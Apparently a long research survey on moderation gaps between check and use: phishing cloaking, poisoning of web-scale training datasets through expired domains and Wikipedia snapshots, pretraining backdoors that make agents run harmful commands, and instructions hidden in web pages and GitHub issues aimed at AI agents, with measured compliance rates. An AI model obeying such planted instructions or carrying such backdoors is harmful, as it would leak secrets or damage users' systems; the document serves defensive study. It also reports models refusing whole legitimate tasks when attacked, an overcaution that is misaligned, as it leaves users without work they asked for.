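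Even the best combination wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless addresses. If it scanned a million pages and 1 in 1,000 were phishing, it would catch 950 phishing sites and raise about 104,000 false alarms. Nakano and colleagues recommend using it only on suspicious addresses, where phishing is much more common. An average run with the cheapest of the three language models they tried took 16.69 seconds and cost $0.002.

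*TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports how often scanners are turned away in daily work. In a two-week pilot, security analysts forwarded 111 suspicious links. Forty no longer worked for anyone. Of the other 71, 18 (25%) returned errors or timed out when a standard automated browser visited, but opened normally for people. A standard crawler would have recorded 58 dead links, nearly a third of which were alive. Measurements that rely on such crawlers probably miscount in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which 61.1% of 15.7 million reported phishing addresses gave errors or timeouts.

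Legitimate sites also block automated visitors, so a refusal does not prove that a page is malicious. The detection rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply that 12 of the 18 pages were phishing and six were harmless. A moderator that judges the resulting error page can miss a phishing page or flag a harmless one. PhishIntention, an older detector that looks for brands and login forms, raised no false alarms on the 53 pages that every tool could open, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct across all 71.

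TraceScope, the system Zhang and colleagues were testing, uses one AI agent to operate a browser as a person would and record the session. A second agent then judges the page from the recording alone. TraceScope detected 65% of the phishing pages in the pilot, while three older detectors found between 7% and 11%. Cloaking only partly explains the older detectors' low rates, since they found no more than 15% of the phishing pages they could open. In a separate test, TraceScope caught two of 12 phishing pages hidden behind a puzzle or similar barrier, no more than the best older detector. Zhang and colleagues expect scanners and evasive sites to keep adapting to each other.

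### Scanning links at delivery and again at the click

Attackers can also evade a scanner by waiting until after the check to make a page malicious. Invernizzi and colleagues noted in passing that an advertiser might do this after ad review, and email gives attackers time to do it because a message can sit in an inbox for hours before anyone opens it. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, describes links that lead to a harmless page while the email filter scans the message and to a phishing page later. They studied 1,551 malicious messages that passed five companies' commercial filters over ten months and that employees then reported.

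Email services responded by checking links a second time. Microsoft says it offers Safe Links because attackers send harmless links and redirect them to malicious sites after delivery. The service scans links before delivery and normally rewrites them so that a click goes through Microsoft first. Microsoft then checks the original address again and either opens the page or shows a warning. Administrators can also hold messages until the first scan is complete, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Safe Links* describes as an additional layer of protection.

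The second check moves t₁ from delivery to the click, so an attacker who waits for the delivery scan to finish now faces another check. The attack window shrinks from hours or days to the short interval between the check and the browser's own request.

According to Microsoft, when a user clicks a link, Safe Links compares the address with a list of known malicious ones and analyses addresses without an established reputation in the background. The first person to click on a new phishing link may therefore reach the page before the analysis is finished. A separate setting, which Microsoft recommends, adds real-time scanning of suspicious links.

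Blocklists also lag behind the attacks. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked with a large financial company to track visits to phishing pages for a year. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit. Browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. Victims made 37.73% of their visits after detection.

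Some clicks bypass the second check. If an administrator turns off link rewriting, the check depends on the email program, and not every program supports it. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a fictional employee using a program without this support clicks on a link that "was legitimate on delivery, but was later weaponized", and is phished because only the first check took place. BetaNews' *Attackers defeat SEGs using… SEGs* (2024) reported that some email gateways did not scan links that another security service had already rewritten, and that attackers were exploiting this. Boulila and colleagues found attackers putting links in QR codes, which people scan with personal phones that the company's defences usually do not cover.

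The fetcher gap also stays open, since a server that recognised the scanner at delivery can recognise it again at the click.

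## Training datasets published as lists of web addresses

Curators of image training datasets fetch millions of pictures, decide which to include, and often publish only a list of addresses. Anyone who wants to train a model from such a list has to download the pictures again. Years can pass between the check, when the curators select the pictures, and the use, when someone later downloads them. For an email link, the gap between the scan and the click may be a few hours.

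### Why these datasets contain no images

LAION-400M, released in 2021 by the non-profit organisation LAION, has about 400 million entries. Each pairs an image's web address with a caption, which LAION took from the descriptive text attached to the image on its web page. In *Questions, answered*, LAION describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION downloaded the pictures and compared each one with its caption using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. It then discarded the pictures. Researchers have to download the ones they need, and LAION suggests the program img2dataset for this.

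In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) attribute the practice of publishing addresses instead of images to storage costs, privacy and copyright. The images in LAION-5B, a dataset with five billion entries, would fill several hundred terabytes. Publishing a list of addresses also means the curator doesn't have to republish other people's photographs.

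The list stores each caption, but the content at the web address can change between the curator's check and the later download. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this gap for poisoning, which means altering training data to change how a model behaves. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the downloader see different content at the same address.

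### Expired domains

A web address depends on a domain name, such as example.com, which its owner rents. If the owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and serve any file at the old addresses. The new owner doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, since every download during the rental will include the new files.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets was exposed in this way. Three were older collections of mostly celebrity faces, and seven paired images with captions. The researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no such domain. They then checked which expired domains a registrar would sell at the normal price, and ranked those by images per dollar.

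With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.01% and 0.61% of the images in each dataset, according to the table in the later edition of the paper. The text of that edition repeats the first edition's range of 0.02% to 0.79%, which was for a budget of $10,000. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of the similar COYO-700M (about 70,000 images) would have cost $60.

Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.15% of its images were on expired domains that could be bought for less than $10,000 in total. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the images, long enough for some of the first domains to expire before publication.

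To find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains listed in each and logged the requests for six months. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, and even the least popular datasets had at least three a month. The true number is probably higher, because they counted a download only if one network address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled.

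An attacker who buys a domain can change the images but not the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing images alone could poison a model. They trained one CLIP model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced some pictures from domains that were for sale for $1,000 in total. For each target they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model misclassified the chosen image for six of ten targets. In a second test, the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on CLIP, wrongly flagged about nine of ten harmless images as unsuitable. Twenty targets in one model are a small sample, but the second result shows that poisoned training data can also corrupt a moderator.

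### The search for earlier attacks

The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

They started with Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset for which they had the original pictures. Only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily, and the owners had saved the pictures in a new format.

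Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M files, so the researchers compared the numerical summaries of the images that LAION had computed with CLIP and published against summaries from their own downloads. By August 2022, nine months after the release, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

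This makes a large attack through purchased domains unlikely, at least up to 2022. The sample could have missed a small one, and 1,000 altered pictures among 183 million changed ones would be hard to find. The search also could not detect an original owner who replaced their own pictures, because it required a change of ownership.

### Shipping a digest with each address

Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a digest to every entry. When the curator collects an image x, they compute its digest h = H(x) and publish h next to the address and the caption. The downloader later fetches some file x′ from the address, computes H(x′), and keeps the file only if

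H(x′) = h

H should be a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. The test works however old the list is. It could also work for pages that a model retrieves live, if somebody kept a digest of the checked copy.

Some datasets already came with digests or hashes, but these gave little protection. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the face collections, had digests but no official program to check them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one per dataset verified the digests. One edition of LAION-5B came with a digest of the address and caption, so the digest stays the same when the picture changes. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints designed to survive small edits such as resizing, but an attacker can alter a harmful picture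 until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

After the researchers contacted the curators, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 digests of the images.

| Datasets | Exact image digests before the study | Exact image digests after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Yes, but most download scripts ignored them | Yes |
| CC3M, CC12M | No | Yes |
| LAION-400M | No | Yes |
| LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang | No | Yes |
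| VGG Face | No | No |
| COYO-700M | No, perceptual hashes only | No, perceptual hashes only |

They also added an option to img2dataset that verifies the digests. About three quarters of the requests to their domains appeared to come from this program, so the change could reach most downloaders, but only if they turn the option on. The program can also resize images as it packages them, according to its page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software. It has to verify each digest before resizing, because the resized file would not match.

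Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so a digest computed from a later download can confirm only that a picture has not changed since that download, not that it is the picture LAION compared with the caption. The digests are also only as trustworthy as the list that contains them. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested recording addresses, captions and digests in a public log, which would expose a curator who gave different lists to different people.

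### Harmless changes that fail the test

The main drawback of digests is that they reject every changed file, and most changes are harmless. Website owners resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of CC3M with 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A downloader who rejected every mismatch would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and kept a third of the original dataset.

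The two older face datasets give an idea of how many rejected pictures were still usable. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the celebrities from files that matched their digests, then tested it on those that did not.

| Dataset | Images listed | Images downloaded | Share of downloads that failed the digest test | Share of failed images in which the classifier recognised the right person |
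|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 58,795 | 20,668 | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| FaceScrub | 106,863 | 51,847 | 29.4% | 88.2% |

In FaceScrub, the test would have rejected about 15,200 pictures, but about 13,400 of them still showed a recognisable face of the right person. PubFig had more real damage, including placeholder images and watermarks across faces.

A picture can look unchanged but no longer match the dataset's annotations. PubFig's list includes coordinates that mark where the face is, and if a website owner resizes the picture, the same coordinates may mark a shoulder or the background. The researchers estimated that resizing explained about 4% of PubFig's failed digests. The digest test correctly rejects these pictures, whereas a perceptual hash would probably accept them.

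So curators have to choose between an exact test that discards much of an old dataset and a tolerant one that a determined attacker can fool. Carlini and colleagues had no solution and called for new kinds of defence.

### How newer datasets handle the problem

Some curators distribute the images themselves instead of only their addresses. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose curators archive the images, partly because other people can change what is at an open web link. They can do this because they believe the images are in the public domain. If they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. *MONET* (2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million captioned images that also includes the image files. It lists the original addresses so that users can trace each image's source, but they don't need to fetch the images from there.

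Copyright often prevents datasets from being distributed as files. *UMAMI* (2026) describes a dataset of 20,492 food pictures but designates only 2,040 for distribution as files, all under open licences or in the public domain. It provides digests for pictures whose source is still online, so that users can detect changes. Stored copies can also be lost. The dataset's creators accidentally overwrote five of their own pictures and could replace three others only with versions that look similar.

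LAION still publishes its datasets as lists of web addresses, including Re-LAION-5B, an edition without known links to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2024). To find those links, LAION used lists of link and image hashes from organisations that combat such material. These hashes identify known bad pictures, whereas the digests proposed by Carlini and colleagues confirm that a picture is the one the curator selected. Removing bad links doesn't stop the content at the remaining links from changing.

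Recent accounts of downloading from such lists deal more with missing and broken files than with replaced ones. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that downloads 100,000 pictures from a list of disaster photographs. The program saves each picture to a temporary file and renames it only after verifying that the download is complete, which keeps out partial files and error pages. A different photograph could still pass this check if it downloaded completely.

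*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a much larger img2dataset download, from a list called DataComp. Of 371.8 million addresses processed, 76.1% returned a file and 39.6% yielded a usable image. Most of the unusable files were images that were too small. Neither percentage measures how many of the usable images were the ones DataComp's curators had seen.

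Text datasets more often come as files, so users can verify a whole file at once. In the Hugging Face discussion *Data Integrity Checksums*, a user asked Together to publish digests for its RedPajama text collection, and the company did. Users can check these digests to confirm that they have the same files as Together, but not whether the pages were sound when a crawler copied them.

### Snapshots that preserve a bad moment

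A stored copy can't change, but it may capture a page at the wrong time. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but people who train models usually use the regular snapshots Wikipedia offers, because it forbids crawling the live site. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot process would copy each article. An attacker could therefore damage an article just before it was copied, and the damage would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon repaired the live page. The researchers called this frontrunning poisoning.

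In split-view poisoning, somebody replaces good content after it passes the check. Frontrunning gets bad content copied before the check, so the later correction never reaches the copy.

The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. They used records of past edits and reversions to estimate that an attacker could have placed malicious edits in the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They did not expect any attacker to reach these numbers, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. Those limits would be less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting a few particular articles.

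They proposed two remedies. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when an article's turn will come. Suppose that the process takes 24 hours and volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit. The chance that the copying falls within those 2.5 hours is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

so about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. The figure would be lower if the attacker could keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

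The second remedy is to copy each article and wait before publishing the copy, applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers had undone about half of the eventually reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so extending the delay from five minutes to a day would cut the share of these edits left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. The corrections should come only from trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Neither remedy helps if no volunteer notices an edit, which is more likely in small languages and on rarely visited pages.

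Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed how it produces snapshots, but its stated reasons concern reliability. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a page on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes moving the exports to a newer system so that Wikimedia can guarantee a level of service and retire the old process. Wikimedia now provides snapshots monthly instead of twice a month. This gives an attacker fewer chances to get a bad edit into a snapshot, but an edit that gets in stays in the latest copy for longer.

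These remedies depend on people who repair pages, and most of the web has no one doing this. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, copies billions of pages about once a month. Someone who buys an expired domain can add text to each new crawl while they own it. A small addition can then become a much larger share of a dataset selected from the archive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that one megabyte of text would be about one part in 400 million of a Common Crawl archive. If the same text were included in CC-100, a multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl, it could make up 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

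### How few altered documents can affect a model

The percentages in the 2023 study may understate the danger. Earlier experiments on language models, such as those in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number.

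Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more clean text. The altered documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present. The behaviour here was producing gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but it did not work with 100. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

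Getting 250 documents into a training set takes many more attempts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comments would survive the process that turns web pages into training data. They simulated the planting on archived pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and filtering kept 5.5% of the pages concerned:

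0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. One defence they suggest is to compare snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. When such text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. The difference fell to 2.6 points after the model was trained on clean examples of instruction following. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

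Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a different behaviour. They altered 0.1% of the training text so that an AI agent would run a harmful command when it encountered a cue, then put the model through three stages of clean training. With a cue that occurs in ordinary requests, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (0.6 billion). The command fetched a program from a fixed web address, so an attacker could replace that program at any time after training.

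The number of documents still mattered a great deal for this behaviour. In a series of single runs with a rarer cue, the rate fell from 20.0% of prompts at 0.1% of the training text to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues did not repeat this test with the ordinary cue, which had worked much better at 0.1%, so it is unknown how few documents the stronger attack needs. In the earlier study, 250 documents were enough to make a raw model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can make a finished agent run a harmful command.

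## Instructions planted in web pages for AI systems to read

Planted text can affect a model long after training, when the model opens a page to answer a question or carry out a task. Greshake and colleagues described this as indirect prompt injection. Because of it, a moderator has to look for instructions as well as violent or fraudulent content. Three large searches published in 2026 give an idea of what a moderator would find.

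### How common planted instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of what Common Crawl collected in October 2025. Their program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed them, largely by hand. They added cases from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages.

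Only the Common Crawl cases can give a rate, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for planted instructions. Common Crawl contributed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

Those pages were on just 285 hosts. Site operators planted 80.6% of the instances themselves, and one operator can easily add the same line to thousands of pages. People who post listings, such as job advertisements, on other people's sites planted 17.6%, and commenters planted 1.8%.

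Across all three sources, the largest group of instructions (8,894 instances) was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Instructions in 4,093 instances were meant to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to make it reveal that it was a machine, and 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a job applicant. Only 13 were requests for secrets. An instance can belong to several groups. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but its main targets were crawlers and scrapers, so much of it may be site owners protesting against data collection.

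The wording was repetitive. The researchers sorted the instances into 363 templates, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. They conclude that defences aimed at these templates could have a large effect. That is true of the instances they found, but they found them by searching for known phrases, so a filter built on similar phrases would be bound to do well on this collection. The collection doesn't show how well such a filter would catch instructions in other words or other languages.

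Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases, then used Gemini to assess the purpose of the suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the document, and people reviewed the results. The harmless categories included pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone, and guidance on how to summarise the page. Other site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep AI agents away. One owner tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

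A small number of instructions were malicious and aimed to steal data or delete the user's files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google found few signs of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several hundred, and it is hard to tell growth from ordinary variation between editions.

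### How long the instructions stay on a page

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. The instructions were already present in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and in 66% of those from a year earlier. An instruction that stays on a page for months does not depend on a time gap between the moderator's fetch and the model's, because it is there for each of them.

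These percentages show how old the instructions were, not how long such instructions usually last, because the sample excluded pages whose owners had removed them before October 2025. In January 2026, the researchers visited the pages that had instructions in their main text and found 34% of those instructions missing. Either the pages had changed (a time gap) or the sites had sent the researchers' automated browser a different version (a fetcher gap). The researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand, but they still describe these cases as ambiguous.

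### The same page as a reviewer and a model read it

Suppose a recipe page has 400 words that a browser displays and another 30 in a comment in its source code, addressed to AI systems. A human reviewer opens the page, reads 400 words about soup and approves it. A model that receives the source code reads 430 words. The server sent both readers the same bytes, b, but the reviewer's text, r₁(b), lacks the 30 words that the model's text, r₂(b), contains. What escaped the check is the difference between them:

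r₂(b) − r₁(b) = the 30 words in the comment

Fetching the page again would not reveal this reading gap. A classifier that judges a screenshot would miss the same 30 words as the human reviewer. A filter that searches only the page's text would miss words drawn inside a picture, even though a model working from screenshots could read them. Khodayari and colleagues note that their own search has this limitation.

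Most of the instructions they found would have escaped a reviewer who looked only at the displayed page.

| What a person would see | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because browsers never display that part of the response | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| Nothing or very little, because the page's design conceals the text | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| The instruction | 236 | 1.5% |
| Unknown, because the instruction was gone by January 2026 | 1,583 | 10.3% |
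| Unknown, because the page would not load | 86 | 0.6% |

Excluding the unknown cases, 13,482 of 13,718 instructions, or 98%, were hidden. That figure is probably a little high, because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility standard for ordinary text, and many people can read somewhat fainter text.

The 98% also overstates what models receive. About half of the instances, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A model reads those only if the program that fetches the page passes them on. If it passes on only the page's text, a moderator that inspects the whole response will flag instructions the model would never have read. The moderator should read the same text as the model, in the same form.

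*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a real case in which a project maintainer and an AI agent "read two different documents". In July 2026, somebody used the code-hosting site GitHub to file a problem report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. On the website, the report looked like an ordinary complaint about a crash. The raw text, which the project's own AI agents receive, also contained a comment directing one of them to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

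### Hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo looked for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives. They searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues (problem reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They had first tried searching one month of data for phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches left after basic filtering were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection.

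Hidden text was common and mostly innocent, appearing in 4.9 million items. Two language models, used one after the other, narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address AI systems. In 60% of those, all the hidden text came from a form that the project gives everyone who files a report, so the poster had not written it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, about 16 per million items. They compare this with roughly 13 per million on the open web, but that figure includes the cases from Censys and Shodan, and the rate for Common Crawl alone is 10 per million.

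In two thirds of the confirmed cases, projects were coordinating their own AI agents, for example by leaving a hidden note that one agent had claimed a task so that others would skip it. Other instructions specified which parts of a form contributors' agents should leave alone, or which language an AI reviewer should write in. Only 43 cases were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

The attacks were rare but targeted. Of the 43, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's internal tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied how the project used it. The most common goal was to steal passwords or other secrets from the agent. When the researchers checked in November, 34 attacks were still online and unchanged, some of them in reports that the maintainers had closed, since closing a report does not remove its text.

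Even a capable model had trouble identifying attacks. The stronger of the two classifiers labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and the reviewers agreed in 32 cases, or 3%. It put the other 11 real attacks in a milder category. Some of its mistakes were understandable, because its input included only the title, the project's name and the hidden text. These didn't show that a comment came from the project's own staff, or that an owner had planted an instruction to test their own agent. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and programs write.

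This is harder on the open web. GitHub records which account posted a comment and how that account is connected to the project, but a fetched page usually doesn't give a moderator this information for each piece of text.

The rate of hidden text for AI systems more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and code changes. The growth came from projects using it to coordinate their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend. There were 15 in June, 11 of them from one account on one day, and four in September.

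### How often models follow the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the instructions they had collected. For each instruction, they gave every model the affected page in four forms and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
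|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

The researchers' explanation is that the page's code contains clues that somebody hid the text. Converting the page to plain text removes the clues, and if the instruction survives the conversion, it looks like any other sentence. The failures, which occurred mainly because long pages exceeded what some models can read at once, account for only part of the difference. Leaving them out raises the rate for source code from 1.1% to

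1.1 / (1 − 0.203) ≈ 1.4%

which is still well below 3.9%. The true effect of the failures may be somewhat larger, because they were most common among the small models, which were also the most likely to comply.

The plain-text rate may be too low for a different reason. An instruction that exists only in a header cannot reach a model that receives plain text. If the 100 samples included any such instructions, the trials counted them as resisted even though the models never received them.

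In six of the trials, a model warned about the planted text but followed it anyway. The trials measured only what a model wrote in a summary. An agent that can send email or run programs has more ways to do harm, although its designers can limit the effects of planted text.

Nakibly and Babo came closer to that situation by replaying their 43 attacks to five newer models. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack had targeted and used simulated tools, so the researchers could record what it tried to do without running any commands. Four models never followed an attacker's instructions. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them in eight of the 43 attacks (19%). Luna is small and fast, and projects are likely to choose that kind of model for an agent that reads every new report.

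In some trials, models resisted the attack by giving no answer, which also blocked the legitimate task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 trials, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. When the researchers removed the hidden comments beforehand, no model complied with the attack, and the models refused less often.

This fits the earlier result on plain text. Removing a page's code can leave a hidden instruction in place while deleting the evidence that it was hidden. Removing the hidden text deletes the instruction, but also deletes any hidden notes that a project's own agents rely on.

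### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies also publish their own test results, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI also trained an automated attacker to generate direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. These succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

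According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, about a quarter less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol if the two tests are comparable.

Luna had the best result of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's indirect tests, but it was the only model to comply in Nakibly and Babo's replay, which also tested Terra. At a success rate of 2.94%, about one of the 43 attempts would be expected to succeed, but eight did. Results from one set of attacks and tools do not carry over to another.

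Anthropic's figures vary just as much with the setting. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 operating a browser, published in May 2026, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without the company's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Both figures are for the model with extended reasoning on. With it off and the safeguards on, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, in coding tasks, attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against its successor, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also states that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an external test of prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan.

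Attackers can also try more than once. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface. As VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 100%

The real figure is lower than independent attempts would produce. Attempts probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks in which an agent is very easy to mislead. With safeguards on, at least one attempt had still succeeded in 57.1% of the scenarios by the 200th attempt.

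All of these figures are for models that the companies have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's newest card, which again covers prompt injection. Moderators still have reason to check pages, given the pattern across the earlier models. Even at a success rate of 2.87%, an agent that read 1,000 pages with attacks like those in OpenAI's test would follow the planted instructions on about 29 pages.

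### Pages that a single crawler cannot find

Common Crawl's archive contains only what sites sent to its crawler. In the notation above, both web searches examined c(u, t, f₁) for one well-known fetcher f₁, while an AI agent receives c(u, t, f₂). A malicious operator could show instructions only to certain AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge, and they would have counted such a page as clean.

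The researchers therefore describe their count as a lower bound. Their search also missed instructions in pictures, in most other languages and in unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl does not reach most pages that require a login. A few errors may inflate the count, because the researchers accepted every match in a header as genuine without reviewing it. They reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

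The pages missing from the archive probably differ from those in it. A site owner who wants to deter scrapers has reason to show the instruction to a prominent crawler like Common Crawl's, while someone who wants to steal from an agent's user has reason to hide it. The archive therefore probably underrepresents serious attacks relative to protests and pranks, which may partly explain the low sophistication that Google observed. Google's search can't confirm the other team's results on this point, because both used the same archive.

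GitHub differs because its servers, not the person who posts a comment, decide what each visitor receives. An attacker there can hide text from people but cannot send one version to Nakibly and Babo's program and another to a project's agent. Their count therefore doesn't miss attacks because of this kind of cloaking, though it does miss others, such as attacks written in plain view. Measuring how many sites on the open web cloak this way requires a comparison like Invernizzi and colleagues', with AI agents among the visitors.

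## Web pages that show AI agents different content

A server that can tell a search engine's crawler from a person can often recognise an AI agent too. In 2025, two security companies demonstrated that a website can use this ability to give an agent a page that its user would never see. They ran the tests on sites they had built and did not measure how often anyone does this on the open web. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a November survey of attacks on AI systems that research a question across many websites, found no work in its core literature that specifically studied this attack.

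### Demonstrations by SPLX and JFrog

SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website the company built for a fictional designer. People who opened the site saw an ordinary portfolio, but AI tools that visited the same address received a page that called the designer unethical and listed invented failures. Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read and operate web pages, repeated the accusations as fact, and so did other AI tools.

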